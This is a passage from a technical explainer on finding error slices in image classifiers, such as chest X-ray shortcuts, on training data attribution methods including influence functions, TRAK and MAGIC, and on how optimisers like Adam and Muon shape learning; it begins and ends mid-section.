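3. It assumes that each image belongs to one of 25 slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions.
4. It starts with slices that each contain mainly one kind of outcome, such as missed collapses or false alarms. It then alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to match.
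5. It ranks the slices by the difference between their labels and their predictions. A slice in which 95% of the images have a positive label and 10% a positive prediction ranks high.
6. To describe a slice, it takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts that of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose own embedding matches the result best.

Steps 3 and 4 search for the slices that maximise

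$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{25}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the network's prediction. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

Suppose that slices A and B are equally large and contain only images of collapsed lungs. The network classifies 95% of A as positive but only 10% of B. A new image of a collapsed lung, which the network classified as negative, has an embedding twice as likely under A as under B. With $\gamma=0$, only the embedding counts, and the image belongs to A with probability 2/3. With $\gamma=1$, the network's prediction also counts. The weights are then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for B, so the image belongs to B with probability 90%.

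In practice an embedding has many numbers, and their combined likelihood can easily be a billion times greater under one slice than under another, so with $\gamma=1$ the prediction would hardly matter. Eyuboglu and colleagues use $\gamma=10$, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by $(0.9/0.05)^{10}$, about 3.6 trillion, so B is still the more likely slice. However, images with little in common may end up together because the network made the same mistake on them. The researchers advise users to lower $\gamma$ if the slices look incoherent.

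Domino was tested on 1,235 cases, each built with a known error slice, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that held elsewhere, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified the slice in only 36% of the cases, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first-choice description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in about the same share of cases.

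Simply sorting the images into correct answers, misses and false alarms often worked better than Domino for finding slices that broke a correlation. The images without drains are one such slice, and the radiologist found it by looking at the misses.

### Other ways to form the groups

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues proposed a simpler method, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). It compresses the values in the tested network's last hidden layer to two numbers per image. It then appends the network's confidence in the correct class, with a small weight, as a third number and clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A person can also plot the images using the first two numbers and inspect them directly.

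PlaneSpot groups images using the tested network's own representation, while Domino uses a separate model's, and neither choice is always better. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation unrelated to the label, such as differences in how a scan was taken. X-rays that share such a property may therefore be scattered across the network's representation, even if the property causes errors. In tests on photographs, Domino's clustering step did nearly 15 points worse when Eyuboglu and colleagues gave it the tested network's representation instead of CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for slices that broke a correlation, presumably because a network that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

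Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use a hospital's reports and scanner settings as well as its images. They trained small networks on sets of chest X-rays, each with one of three planted flaws. In the first, medical devices were correlated with the absence of a collapsed lung, the reverse of the drain problem. In the second, only 2% of the enlarged hearts in training appeared in side views. In the third, 30% of the abnormal front views had the wrong label. The scores below are precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group.

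| Information used | Shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and scanner data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and scanner data | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Scanner data | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

More information did not always help, and grouping helped little or not at all when the flaw was wrong labels. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the scanner data record whether an X-ray is a side view. The scores also overstate the method's performance, because each is for the best of up to five slices, and picking the best one requires already knowing which images the method was meant to find.

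The framework then lists words that are more common in the records of a slice's images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. It produced words such as "tube" and "line" for the devices and "portable" for the wrong labels, though "portable" is useful only to someone who knows that portable machines take front views.

All these methods describe a slice after the fact, using something other than the network's own reasoning. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It changes one predicted concept at a time to find those with the most influence on the misclassified images. It then clusters these images by their scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most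 affect which cluster an image belongs to.

On four collections of photographs and digits, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same networks. Part of the advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. None of the collections was medical. The method also needs training images with concept labels that cover the cause of the errors, so it couldn't identify chest drains as a cause unless "chest drain" was one of the labelled concepts.

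### Blind spots planted in synthetic pictures

On real images, nobody has a complete list of a network's error slices, so a group that matches no known slice may be a false alarm or a discovery. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this doubt. It generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. A blind spot is a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. Every training picture in a blind spot has the wrong label. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

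Plumb and colleagues counted a returned group as belonging to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images came from that blind spot. They counted a blind spot as discovered if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots discovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no blind spot.

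They compared PlaneSpot and Domino with two older methods: Spotlight, which searches for regions where the network's loss is high, and Barlow, which uses a decision tree. The test covered 100 networks with one to three blind spots each. They then planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Synthetic: discovery rate | Synthetic: false discovery rate | Photographs: discovery rate |
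| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The best method found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs, even with the easier thresholds. The photograph experiments have no false discovery rate because their networks may have had blind spots that nobody planted. The low false discovery rates for synthetic pictures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out networks on which a method discovered nothing.

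A large part of the failures came from methods merging separate blind spots into one group. Suppose two blind spots contain 100 pictures each and a method returns all 200 as one group. The network fails on every picture, but only half of the group comes from each blind spot, so the method has discovered neither. A person looking at the group would also struggle to describe it. All four methods did worse on networks with more blind spots, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined ones. Blind spots that depended on the square's position in the picture were hard for every method.

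Two settings of Spotlight had the same average discovery rate, but one found broad blind spots and the other found narrow ones. A developer who doesn't know the blind spots in advance can't tune the settings to find them.

### Do people draw the right conclusion?

Someone still has to look at a group of images and say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this with 15 computer science students and a network that detected objects in COCO photographs and had no deliberately planted flaws. The students looked at sets of 20 images, each chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's errors, and described a group on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then searched for images that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. A description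 counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the network's accuracy for that object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which at least 15 matching images were found. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. An accuracy measured on 15 images can easily be off by more than ten points. Domino did better than PlaneSpot here but worse in SpotCheck, so success at finding planted blind spots may not carry over to natural ones.

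Students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all descriptions based on the two methods (61%). Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

An example from Plumb and colleagues shows how a coherent group of images can mislead. A network correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people, and a discovery method that looks for errors returns the other 10%. The user sees that all the misclassified images returned show zebras with people, and wrongly concludes that the network can't handle such photographs.

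### Ten errors in fifty images

Chance can produce the same mistake without any bias in the choice of images. Suppose a network has an error rate of 8% everywhere and so has no error slices at all. A set of 50 images will contain four errors on average. The probability of ten or more, an apparent error rate of at least 20%, is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{50}{k}\,0.08^{k}\,0.92^{50-k}\approx 0.0056 .$$

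This would be good evidence of a problem if the slice had been chosen in advance. But combining a few recorded properties in twos and threes can give 1,000 candidates. Among 1,000 independent slices of 50 images, an average of about 5.6 will have ten or more errors by chance, and the probability of at least one is 99.6%. If the slices overlap, the expected number is still 5.6, but the false alarms tend to occur together, so several similar slices may look like separate evidence of the same problem.

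One remedy is to raise the threshold to 14 errors per slice, the lowest that keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 below 5%. But a slice with a true error rate of 20% would reach 14 errors only 11% of the time, so this threshold would miss most of the slices worth finding.

Testing flagged slices on new images works better than using a stricter threshold. An auditor can keep the threshold at ten errors, write down what the images in each flagged slice have in common, collect 50 new images that fit the description, and again require ten errors. On average, only 0.03 of the 1,000 chance slices pass both rounds, about as few as pass the strict threshold. A real slice with a 20% error rate passes both rounds 31% of the time, almost three times as often as it passes the strict threshold. The new images are needed only for the few slices that pass the first round.

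This second round is even more important for slice discovery methods than for a search through fixed candidates. Domino uses the classifier's errors to form its slices, so a high error rate on the same images is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on new images.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a test for a trend. A language model proposes descriptions such as "bicycle at night", a second model scores how well each object fits, and the method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. This uses more information than sorting objects into those that fit and those that don't. However, the main version of the test slides a window along the ranked objects and uses the steepest slope it finds. Windows can contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many noisy slopes can be steep by chance, so checking the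 result on fresh data would be useful here too.

### One gap, four possible causes

Confirming an error slice doesn't show why the network fails on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found similar gaps in several kinds of X-ray and suggested four causes.

- **A shortcut.** The network relies on the chest drain, so it misses collapsed lungs without one.
- **Too few examples.** A hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases.
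- **Wrong labels.** On the X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands, the AUC for worn joints was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Worn joints were common, but the labels marked only 60% of them as abnormal.
- **Harder images.** The hip network detected 90.0% of the fractures that were difficult to see.

These examples are less clear-cut than the list suggests, because difficult fractures were also rare and worn joints are also hard to see. Rarity alone doesn't always cause errors. The network for arms, shoulders and hands did best on X-rays with metal implants (0.98), which were fairly uncommon. In SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues tried to create blind spots by leaving all the relevant pictures out of training, but this failed for all 50 networks. Mislabeling half the pictures in a blind spot worked for 36 of the 50.

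The network's AUC was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with chest drains and 0.77 on those without, a gap that could have several causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the network to do better on X-rays with drains because a drain is easy to see and because these X-rays were more common and had better labels. The gap could also arise because untreated collapses are smaller and harder to spot.

Adding X-rays of untreated collapses to the training data both provides more examples of them and weakens the link between drains and collapsed lungs. If the gap then closes, either change could be the reason. To separate the two causes, we have to change one and hold the other fixed, as in these invented training sets.

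| Training set | Collapsed, drain | Collapsed, no drain | Not collapsed, drain | Not collapsed, no drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| More of everything | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Drain uninformative | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

The second set has twice as many untreated collapses, but a drain predicts the label as well as before. The gap should shrink if a shortage of examples is the cause, but most of it should remain if the shortcut is the cause. The third set has the original 200 untreated collapses, but now 20% of the X-rays in each class show a drain, so a drain no longer helps predict the label. The AUC for untreated collapses should then rise if the shortcut is the cause, but not if the shortage is. Each set needs several training runs, because networks trained on the same data differ somewhat by chance.

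One can also test for the shortcut without retraining the network, by erasing the drain from X-rays of treated patients and measuring how far the score for "collapsed lung" falls. For comparison, one should erase a similar strip elsewhere in the image, since the editing itself may affect the score.

Radiologists can test for wrong labels by relabeling the images in the slice without seeing the network's answers, ideally using other scans of the same patients. If scoring the network against the corrected test labels closes the gap, many of its apparent errors were correct answers. If the gap remains, wrong training labels may still be the cause, and checking this requires correcting them and retraining the network.

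One can test whether untreated collapses are harder to detect by comparing them with treated collapses of the same size, and by checking whether radiologists also miss more of the untreated ones. If the gap in the classifier's performance disappears at equal size, that suggests the untreated cases were harder, rather than that the classifier relied on the drain.

CB-SLICE can help narrow down the cause of errors without retraining, by showing whether the network misidentified a concept or identified all the important ones correctly and still chose the wrong class. In one set of digit pairs, 90% of the images showing two ones were red. The network misclassified the rest, even though it identified both digits correctly. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to too few examples of two ones in other colours. But colour was also a shortcut in these images, and only changing the training data,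 as in the two cases above, could show how much each factor contributed.

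## CIFAR-10 networks: tracing a prediction to training images

Changing the training data and retraining, as proposed for the chest-drain problem, would explain a pattern of errors. The same approach can explain a single prediction by showing how a test image's logit changes when certain training images are left out. Researchers often test methods for estimating this change on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The images are tiny, so training a small network takes minutes, and researchers can check an estimate by leaving the images out and retraining.

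### Leaving images out

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training image, trains a new network from scratch and compares the logits. But a number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the images, so changing the seed changes the logits even if the data stay the same. Removing one of the 50,000 images usually changes the logits much less than changing the seed does.

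In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". For example, if removing an image shifts the average logit by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, we would have to train 80,000 networks with the image and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error.

It is more efficient to leave out many images at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this in *Datamodels* (2022). They drew random subsets of the training images, trained a network on each subset $S$, recorded its output $f(S)$ for one target image, and fitted a linear model:

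$$f(S)\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i .$$

LIME does something similar when it hides random segments of a photograph and fits a linear model to the results. Here the coefficient $w_i$ estimates how much including image $i$ in the training set raises the output, regardless of which other images are included.

Each target image needs its own linear model with 50,000 coefficients. *Datamodels* sets out to fit one for every test and training image, for a total of three billion coefficients. The same retrained networks can be used for all the targets, but ordinary least squares needs more networks than coefficients, so more than 50,000. Fewer are enough if most coefficients are close to zero.

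The linear model is exact for the bird classifier after one step if we always divide the loss by ten, because each image then adds a fixed amount to the logit. After more steps, each image's effect depends on which others are present, so the linear model is only approximate.

### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied a technique from robust statistics that needs no retraining. It estimates how a prediction would change if one training image counted slightly less, then extrapolates to removing the image.

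Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training images when the network has weights $\theta$, and $\ell_k(\theta)$ the loss on image $k$. Now train on $L-\varepsilon\ell_k$ instead. With $\varepsilon=0$ the image counts fully, and with $\varepsilon=1/N$ it is gone. If training finds the minimum, all slopes there are zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon))=0 .$$

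Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla\ell_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. To estimate the effect of removing the image on a test logit $m$, we multiply by $1/N$ and by the slopes of $m$:

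$$\text{change in } m\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k .$$

Removing a training image pushes the weights at the loss minimum in some direction, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into the distance the minimum moves. The minimum moves farther in directions where the loss curves less. For example, the same push moves it forty times as far in a direction where the curvature is 0.1 as in one where it is 4.

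The formula doesn't apply to the bird classifier as it stands. A linear rule separates its ten training images, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights gives the loss a minimum, at which the waterbird on land has a logit of +0.31. We can then compare the formula's predictions with the results of retraining, again dividing the loss by ten throughout.

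| Image left out | Predicted change in logit | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One with a matching background | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| The landbird on water | −0.72 | −1.23 |

The estimate is good for an ordinary image, but it captures less than 60% of the effect of the most important one. As the landbird on water counts for less in training, the classifier gets worse at it and its gradient grows, so each further reduction has a larger effect than the last, which a straight-line extrapolation misses. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data even in logistic regression, especially when the model has at least about as many weights as training examples. They propose a rescaled formula that takes only slightly more computation.

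Deep networks violate the assumptions more seriously. Their loss has many minima, training often stops before reaching any of them, and in some directions the loss is so flat that $H$ has no inverse. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reports that earlier research found influence calculations for such networks can track a "proximal" response rather than the result of leave-one-out retraining. The proximal response is roughly that of a network that stays close to its present state.

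Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a weaker condition under which the formula still makes sense. They differentiate through the steps of stochastic gradient descent and prove that, if the network settles at a local minimum, the result approaches the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions. In a small regression task, the two kinds of prediction were about 90% correlated late in training.

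### Two approximations: EK-FAC and TRAK

A small CIFAR-10 network can have ten million weights, so its Hessian would have 100 trillion entries. EK-FAC, a widely used method, approximates the Hessian in a form that takes little compute to invert.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023. It makes three approximations, which *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines separately. TRAK first replaces the network with a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output. It then uses a standard shortcut for linear models to estimate the effect of leaving out each training image. Finally, it compresses each gradient by random projection, from millions of numbers to a few thousand. To reduce noise, users average the results over several trained networks.

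### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed, so that the same data always produce the same network, and gives each of the 50,000 training images an adjustable weight in the training loss, normally 1. The final loss on a test image then depends only on these data weights, and MAGIC computes its exact derivative with respect to each one, without approximating the Hessian.

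The calculation runs backwards through training:

1. Start with the slopes of the test loss with respect to the network's final weights.
2. Go back one training step and reload the network's state and the batch of images from that step.
3. Work out how the data weight of each image in the batch affected the test loss through that step, and add the result to the image's total.
4. Convert the slopes into slopes with respect to the network's weights before that step.
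5. Repeat from 2 until the start of training.

An image's total includes indirect effects. An image that changes the network early on also changes how strongly other images pull later. Simply adding up an image's own pulls, as the first section did for the birds and as path kernels do exactly for larger networks, answers a different question. For the landbird on water after eight steps, we can compare three numbers:

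| What we calculate | Effect on the logit of the waterbird on land |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of the landbird's own pulls | +1.45 |
| Derivative with respect to its data weight | +1.02 |
| Loss in logit if we leave it out and retrain | 1.35 |

Even an exact derivative can therefore give a poor prediction of the effect of removing a tenth of the data. Removing one image out of 50,000 is a much smaller change, so the method should be more accurate on CIFAR-10.

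MAGIC works only if small changes in the data weights have well-behaved effects, which is not the case for many standard training procedures. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) shows how sensitive the adjustment of a training procedure can be to a small constant in the update rule, using a model that learns arithmetic. With the constant at zero, the influence scores were not finite. At $10^{-6}$ they predicted the results of retraining very well, and at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

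Ilyas and Engstrom worked around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The influence scores then exclude everything the network learned in those steps, so they could miss shortcuts, which networks may learn early. Almost two-thirds of the reliance on the background that the bird classifier acquired over eight steps came in the first step.

### Scoring the predictions

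The usual test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains on each and records the output for a test image. The method being tested predicts the same outputs, usually by adding up its scores for the images in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test images:

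$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\Bigl(\bigl[\hat f_q(S_1),\dots,\hat f_q(S_M)\bigr],\ \bigl[f_q(S_1),\dots,f_q(S_M)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the number of test images, $M$ the number of subsets and $\hat f$ the prediction. Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the score is 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. A method that predicts all changes at half their true size can still score 1.

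When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while TRAK and EK-FAC scored about 0.25. Part of this gap comes from the test, which used MAGIC to predict the behaviour of the particular run it had analysed, with the same seed, whereas the older methods estimate the average over many seeds.

The methods also differ in running time. For one test image, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But their running time hardly rises with more test images, while MAGIC has to go back through training for each one. Running MAGIC on all 10,000 test images would take as long as training 30,000 to 50,000 networks, so retraining on random subsets becomes a serious alternative.

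In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by running the backward pass, or replay, on weighted mixtures of test images. Their method, SPELL, estimates the influences for every test image from a few such replays. They averaged results over ten seeds, with 500 test images and 300 retrained networks per test.

| Method | Replays | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
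| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

We would expect MAGIC's lower score at 5% because it extrapolates in a straight line. SPELL's savings come with a large loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that a method can have a better LDS but estimate individual influences less accurately. With 100 replays, their other method, MAGE, recovered the table of influences with a relative error of 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL, yet its LDS at 1% was only 0.34. The error mostly reflects test images with large influences, while the LDS counts all test images equally. Someone who wants to find the training images with the largest effects should therefore not choose a method by its LDS alone.

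### A different seed, a different answer

Retraining the bird classifier on the same data always gives the same weights, because nothing in its training is random, but the weights of a CIFAR-10 network also depend on the random seed. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained 12,000 ResNet-9 networks, using 40 seeds for each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images each). They measured the margin by which the logit of the correct class exceeded the others. For a typical test image, this margin had 3.43 times as much variance between seeds as between halves of the data.

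This noise lowers the LDS of every method that predicts the average over seeds. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two variances and the researcher averages $R$ retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation shrinks from $\rho$ to

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

With $\lambda=3.43$, a method that predicted the average perfectly would get these scores:

| Retrainings per subset | Highest possible correlation |
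| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.96 |

Five retrainings per subset is a common choice, so noise between seeds may make a published score of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 look worse than it is. Vary and colleagues correct for this noise by training at least two networks per subset, estimating the variance between seeds and subtracting it. The noise was much weaker in their two language tasks, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.39, perhaps because those networks started from pretrained weights.

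*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports CIFAR-10 scores that vary substantially between seeds. It leaves open whether the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effect of individual images. The measured noise makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

Fixing the seed, as MAGIC does, removes the noise from the test, but an influence score then describes only one run. *MathaMAGICal* warns that rankings may not carry over to another seed. An engineer investigating a mistake by a network already in use only needs scores for the run that produced it, but someone deciding which images to collect for the next network needs scores averaged over runs.

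Recent research goes beyond averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks, so that removing an image changes the distribution. They define influence as any measure of that change, such as:

- the shift in the average output
- the rise or fall in the variance between runs
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other

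The training examples that most affect the average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much predictions vary between runs. In an experiment fitting curves to a handful of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another hardly shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more, so a score based on averages would have missed its importance. Removing certain handwritten digits made a network's output more consistent between runs. *f-INE* (2025) likewise compares two distributions, one with the training example and one without, after showing that influence scores are inconsistent across seeds.

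### Grouping errors by the images behind them

Influence scores also offer a way to find error slices. Domino and PlaneSpot group images that have similar embeddings, but a model can misclassify similar images for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a four-step method that groups test images by which training images influenced the model's predictions for them.

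1. For each test image $z$, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the network's weights.
2. Approximate the inverse Hessian as $M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and small, usually 100 × 100.
3. Turn each gradient into an influence embedding, $\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. The product of two images' embeddings, multiplied number by number and added up, is the estimated influence of one on the other.
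4. Cluster the test images by their embeddings with k-means.

InfEmbed can also keep splitting clusters until it finds slices that meet a user's rule, such as at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. To explain a slice, it adds up the embeddings of its images and looks for the training images that most increase the total loss on the slice. Wang and colleagues call these training images the slice's opponents.

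If we use only the weights of the last layer and leave out the Hessian, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x' ,$$

where $x$ is an image's representation in the last hidden layer, $y$ its label as a list of zeros and a one, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. So two images end up together if the network represents them similarly and makes the same kind of mistake on them. Domino also combines content with mistakes, but its users have to choose how much each counts.

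Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 cases with known slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues had used for Domino. The scores are precision-at-10.

| Planted flaw | Photographs: Domino | Photographs: InfEmbed | Medical images: Domino | Medical images: InfEmbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare group | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Shortcut | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

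On medical recordings over time, Domino was better at finding wrong labels (0.90 against 0.81) and InfEmbed at the other two. InfEmbed's slices were also more "coherent" in almost all cases, but this is weak evidence because its clustering step minimises the same quantity used to measure coherence. In a version of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots and PlaneSpot 85%, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty. InfEmbed also returned more groups that matched no blind spot (15% against 7%).

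The method's main advantage over grouping by appearance is that it links errors to training images. On 5,000 ImageNet test images, it found 25 slices with a combined accuracy of 34.9%. One slice contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. The slice's strongest opponents came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network confuses clock hands with thin snakes. To test this, one could erase the hands from those training images, retrain the network and see whether accuracy on the slice improves.

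They also added a tag, stripes or blur to every training X-ray of one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test X-rays unmarked. For each mark, InfEmbed found a slice of misclassified mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of the slice's opponents were marked training images. This improves on the earlier study of planted shortcuts, in which influence functions pointed to marked images only if the user explained a marked image. Here the marked X-rays were opponents because they harmed the predictions for unmarked X-rays of the same class, just as the five waterbirds on water harmed the prediction for the waterbird on land. Training a network on unmarked X-rays would show how many opponents come from the same class even without the marks.

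The errors still have to occur in the test data. If every test X-ray of that age group had also carried the mark, there might have been no slice to find, as with the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

### What the responsible images don't explain

Someone looking at the opponents of the snake slice has to guess that the hand matters, not the dial or the numerals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the user to work out which feature matters. Knowing the right feature would still not explain why training made the network rely on it instead of other features it could have used in the images.

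MAGIC's calculation passes through the update rule at every step, but it measures only the effect of changing the data while the rule stays fixed. In the bird example, gradient descent misclassified the waterbird on land after one step, while the sign rule classified it correctly. Under the sign rule, leaving out any one of the ten images changes none of the signs and therefore none of the weights, so every image has an influence of zero. Both classifiers were trained on the same images, so only the update rule can explain why they differ.

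## Digits with a coloured mark: the same data under three update rules

Researchers isolate the effect of the update rule by training the same network on the same data several times and changing only the optimiser, the part of the training program that applies the rule. Recent comparisons mostly cover three optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon. Adam has long been the default for most networks. Muon is newer and usually trains networks faster. DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model.

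### From gradient to step

Let $W_t$ be a matrix of weights at step $t$, $G_t$ the gradient of the loss for those weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In this notation, gradient descent is

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,G_t .$$

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$M_t=\beta_1M_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)G_t,\qquad V_t=\beta_2V_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,G_t\odot G_t,$$

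$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The product $\odot$, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$.

At the first step, the averages contain only one gradient, so Adam divides each entry of $G$ by its own absolute value, which gives +1 or −1. Adam's first step therefore uses only the gradient's sign, like the rule that correctly classified the waterbird on land. At later steps, a weight whose gradient stays the same still moves by about the full learning rate, even if the gradient is small. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because its average gradient is close to zero while its average squared gradient is not. Theorists often replace Adam with sign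 descent, which uses only the sign at every step.

Muon works on the whole matrix instead of on single entries. Any matrix can be factored as $P\Sigma Q^{\top}$, where the columns of $P$ and $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each pair of directions. Muon factors a running average of the gradient in this way and sets all the nonzero singular values to one:

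$$M_t=P_t\Sigma_tQ_t^{\top},\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,P_tQ_t^{\top}.$$

Factoring the matrix at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result.

Suppose a layer has the gradient matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

in which the 3 belongs to a strong feature and the 0.5 to a weak one. Gradient descent moves six times as far along the strong feature as along the weak one. Adam's first step and Muon both move equally far along each.

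In a real network, a feature rarely has a weight to itself. If we rotate both features by 45 degrees, so that each involves all four weights, the gradient matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.75&1.25\\1.25&1.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix still has singular values 3 and 0.5, so gradient descent and Muon divide their steps as before. But all four entries are positive, so Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, which is entirely along the strong feature.

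| Update rule | Separate weights: strong, weak | Shared weights: strong, weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
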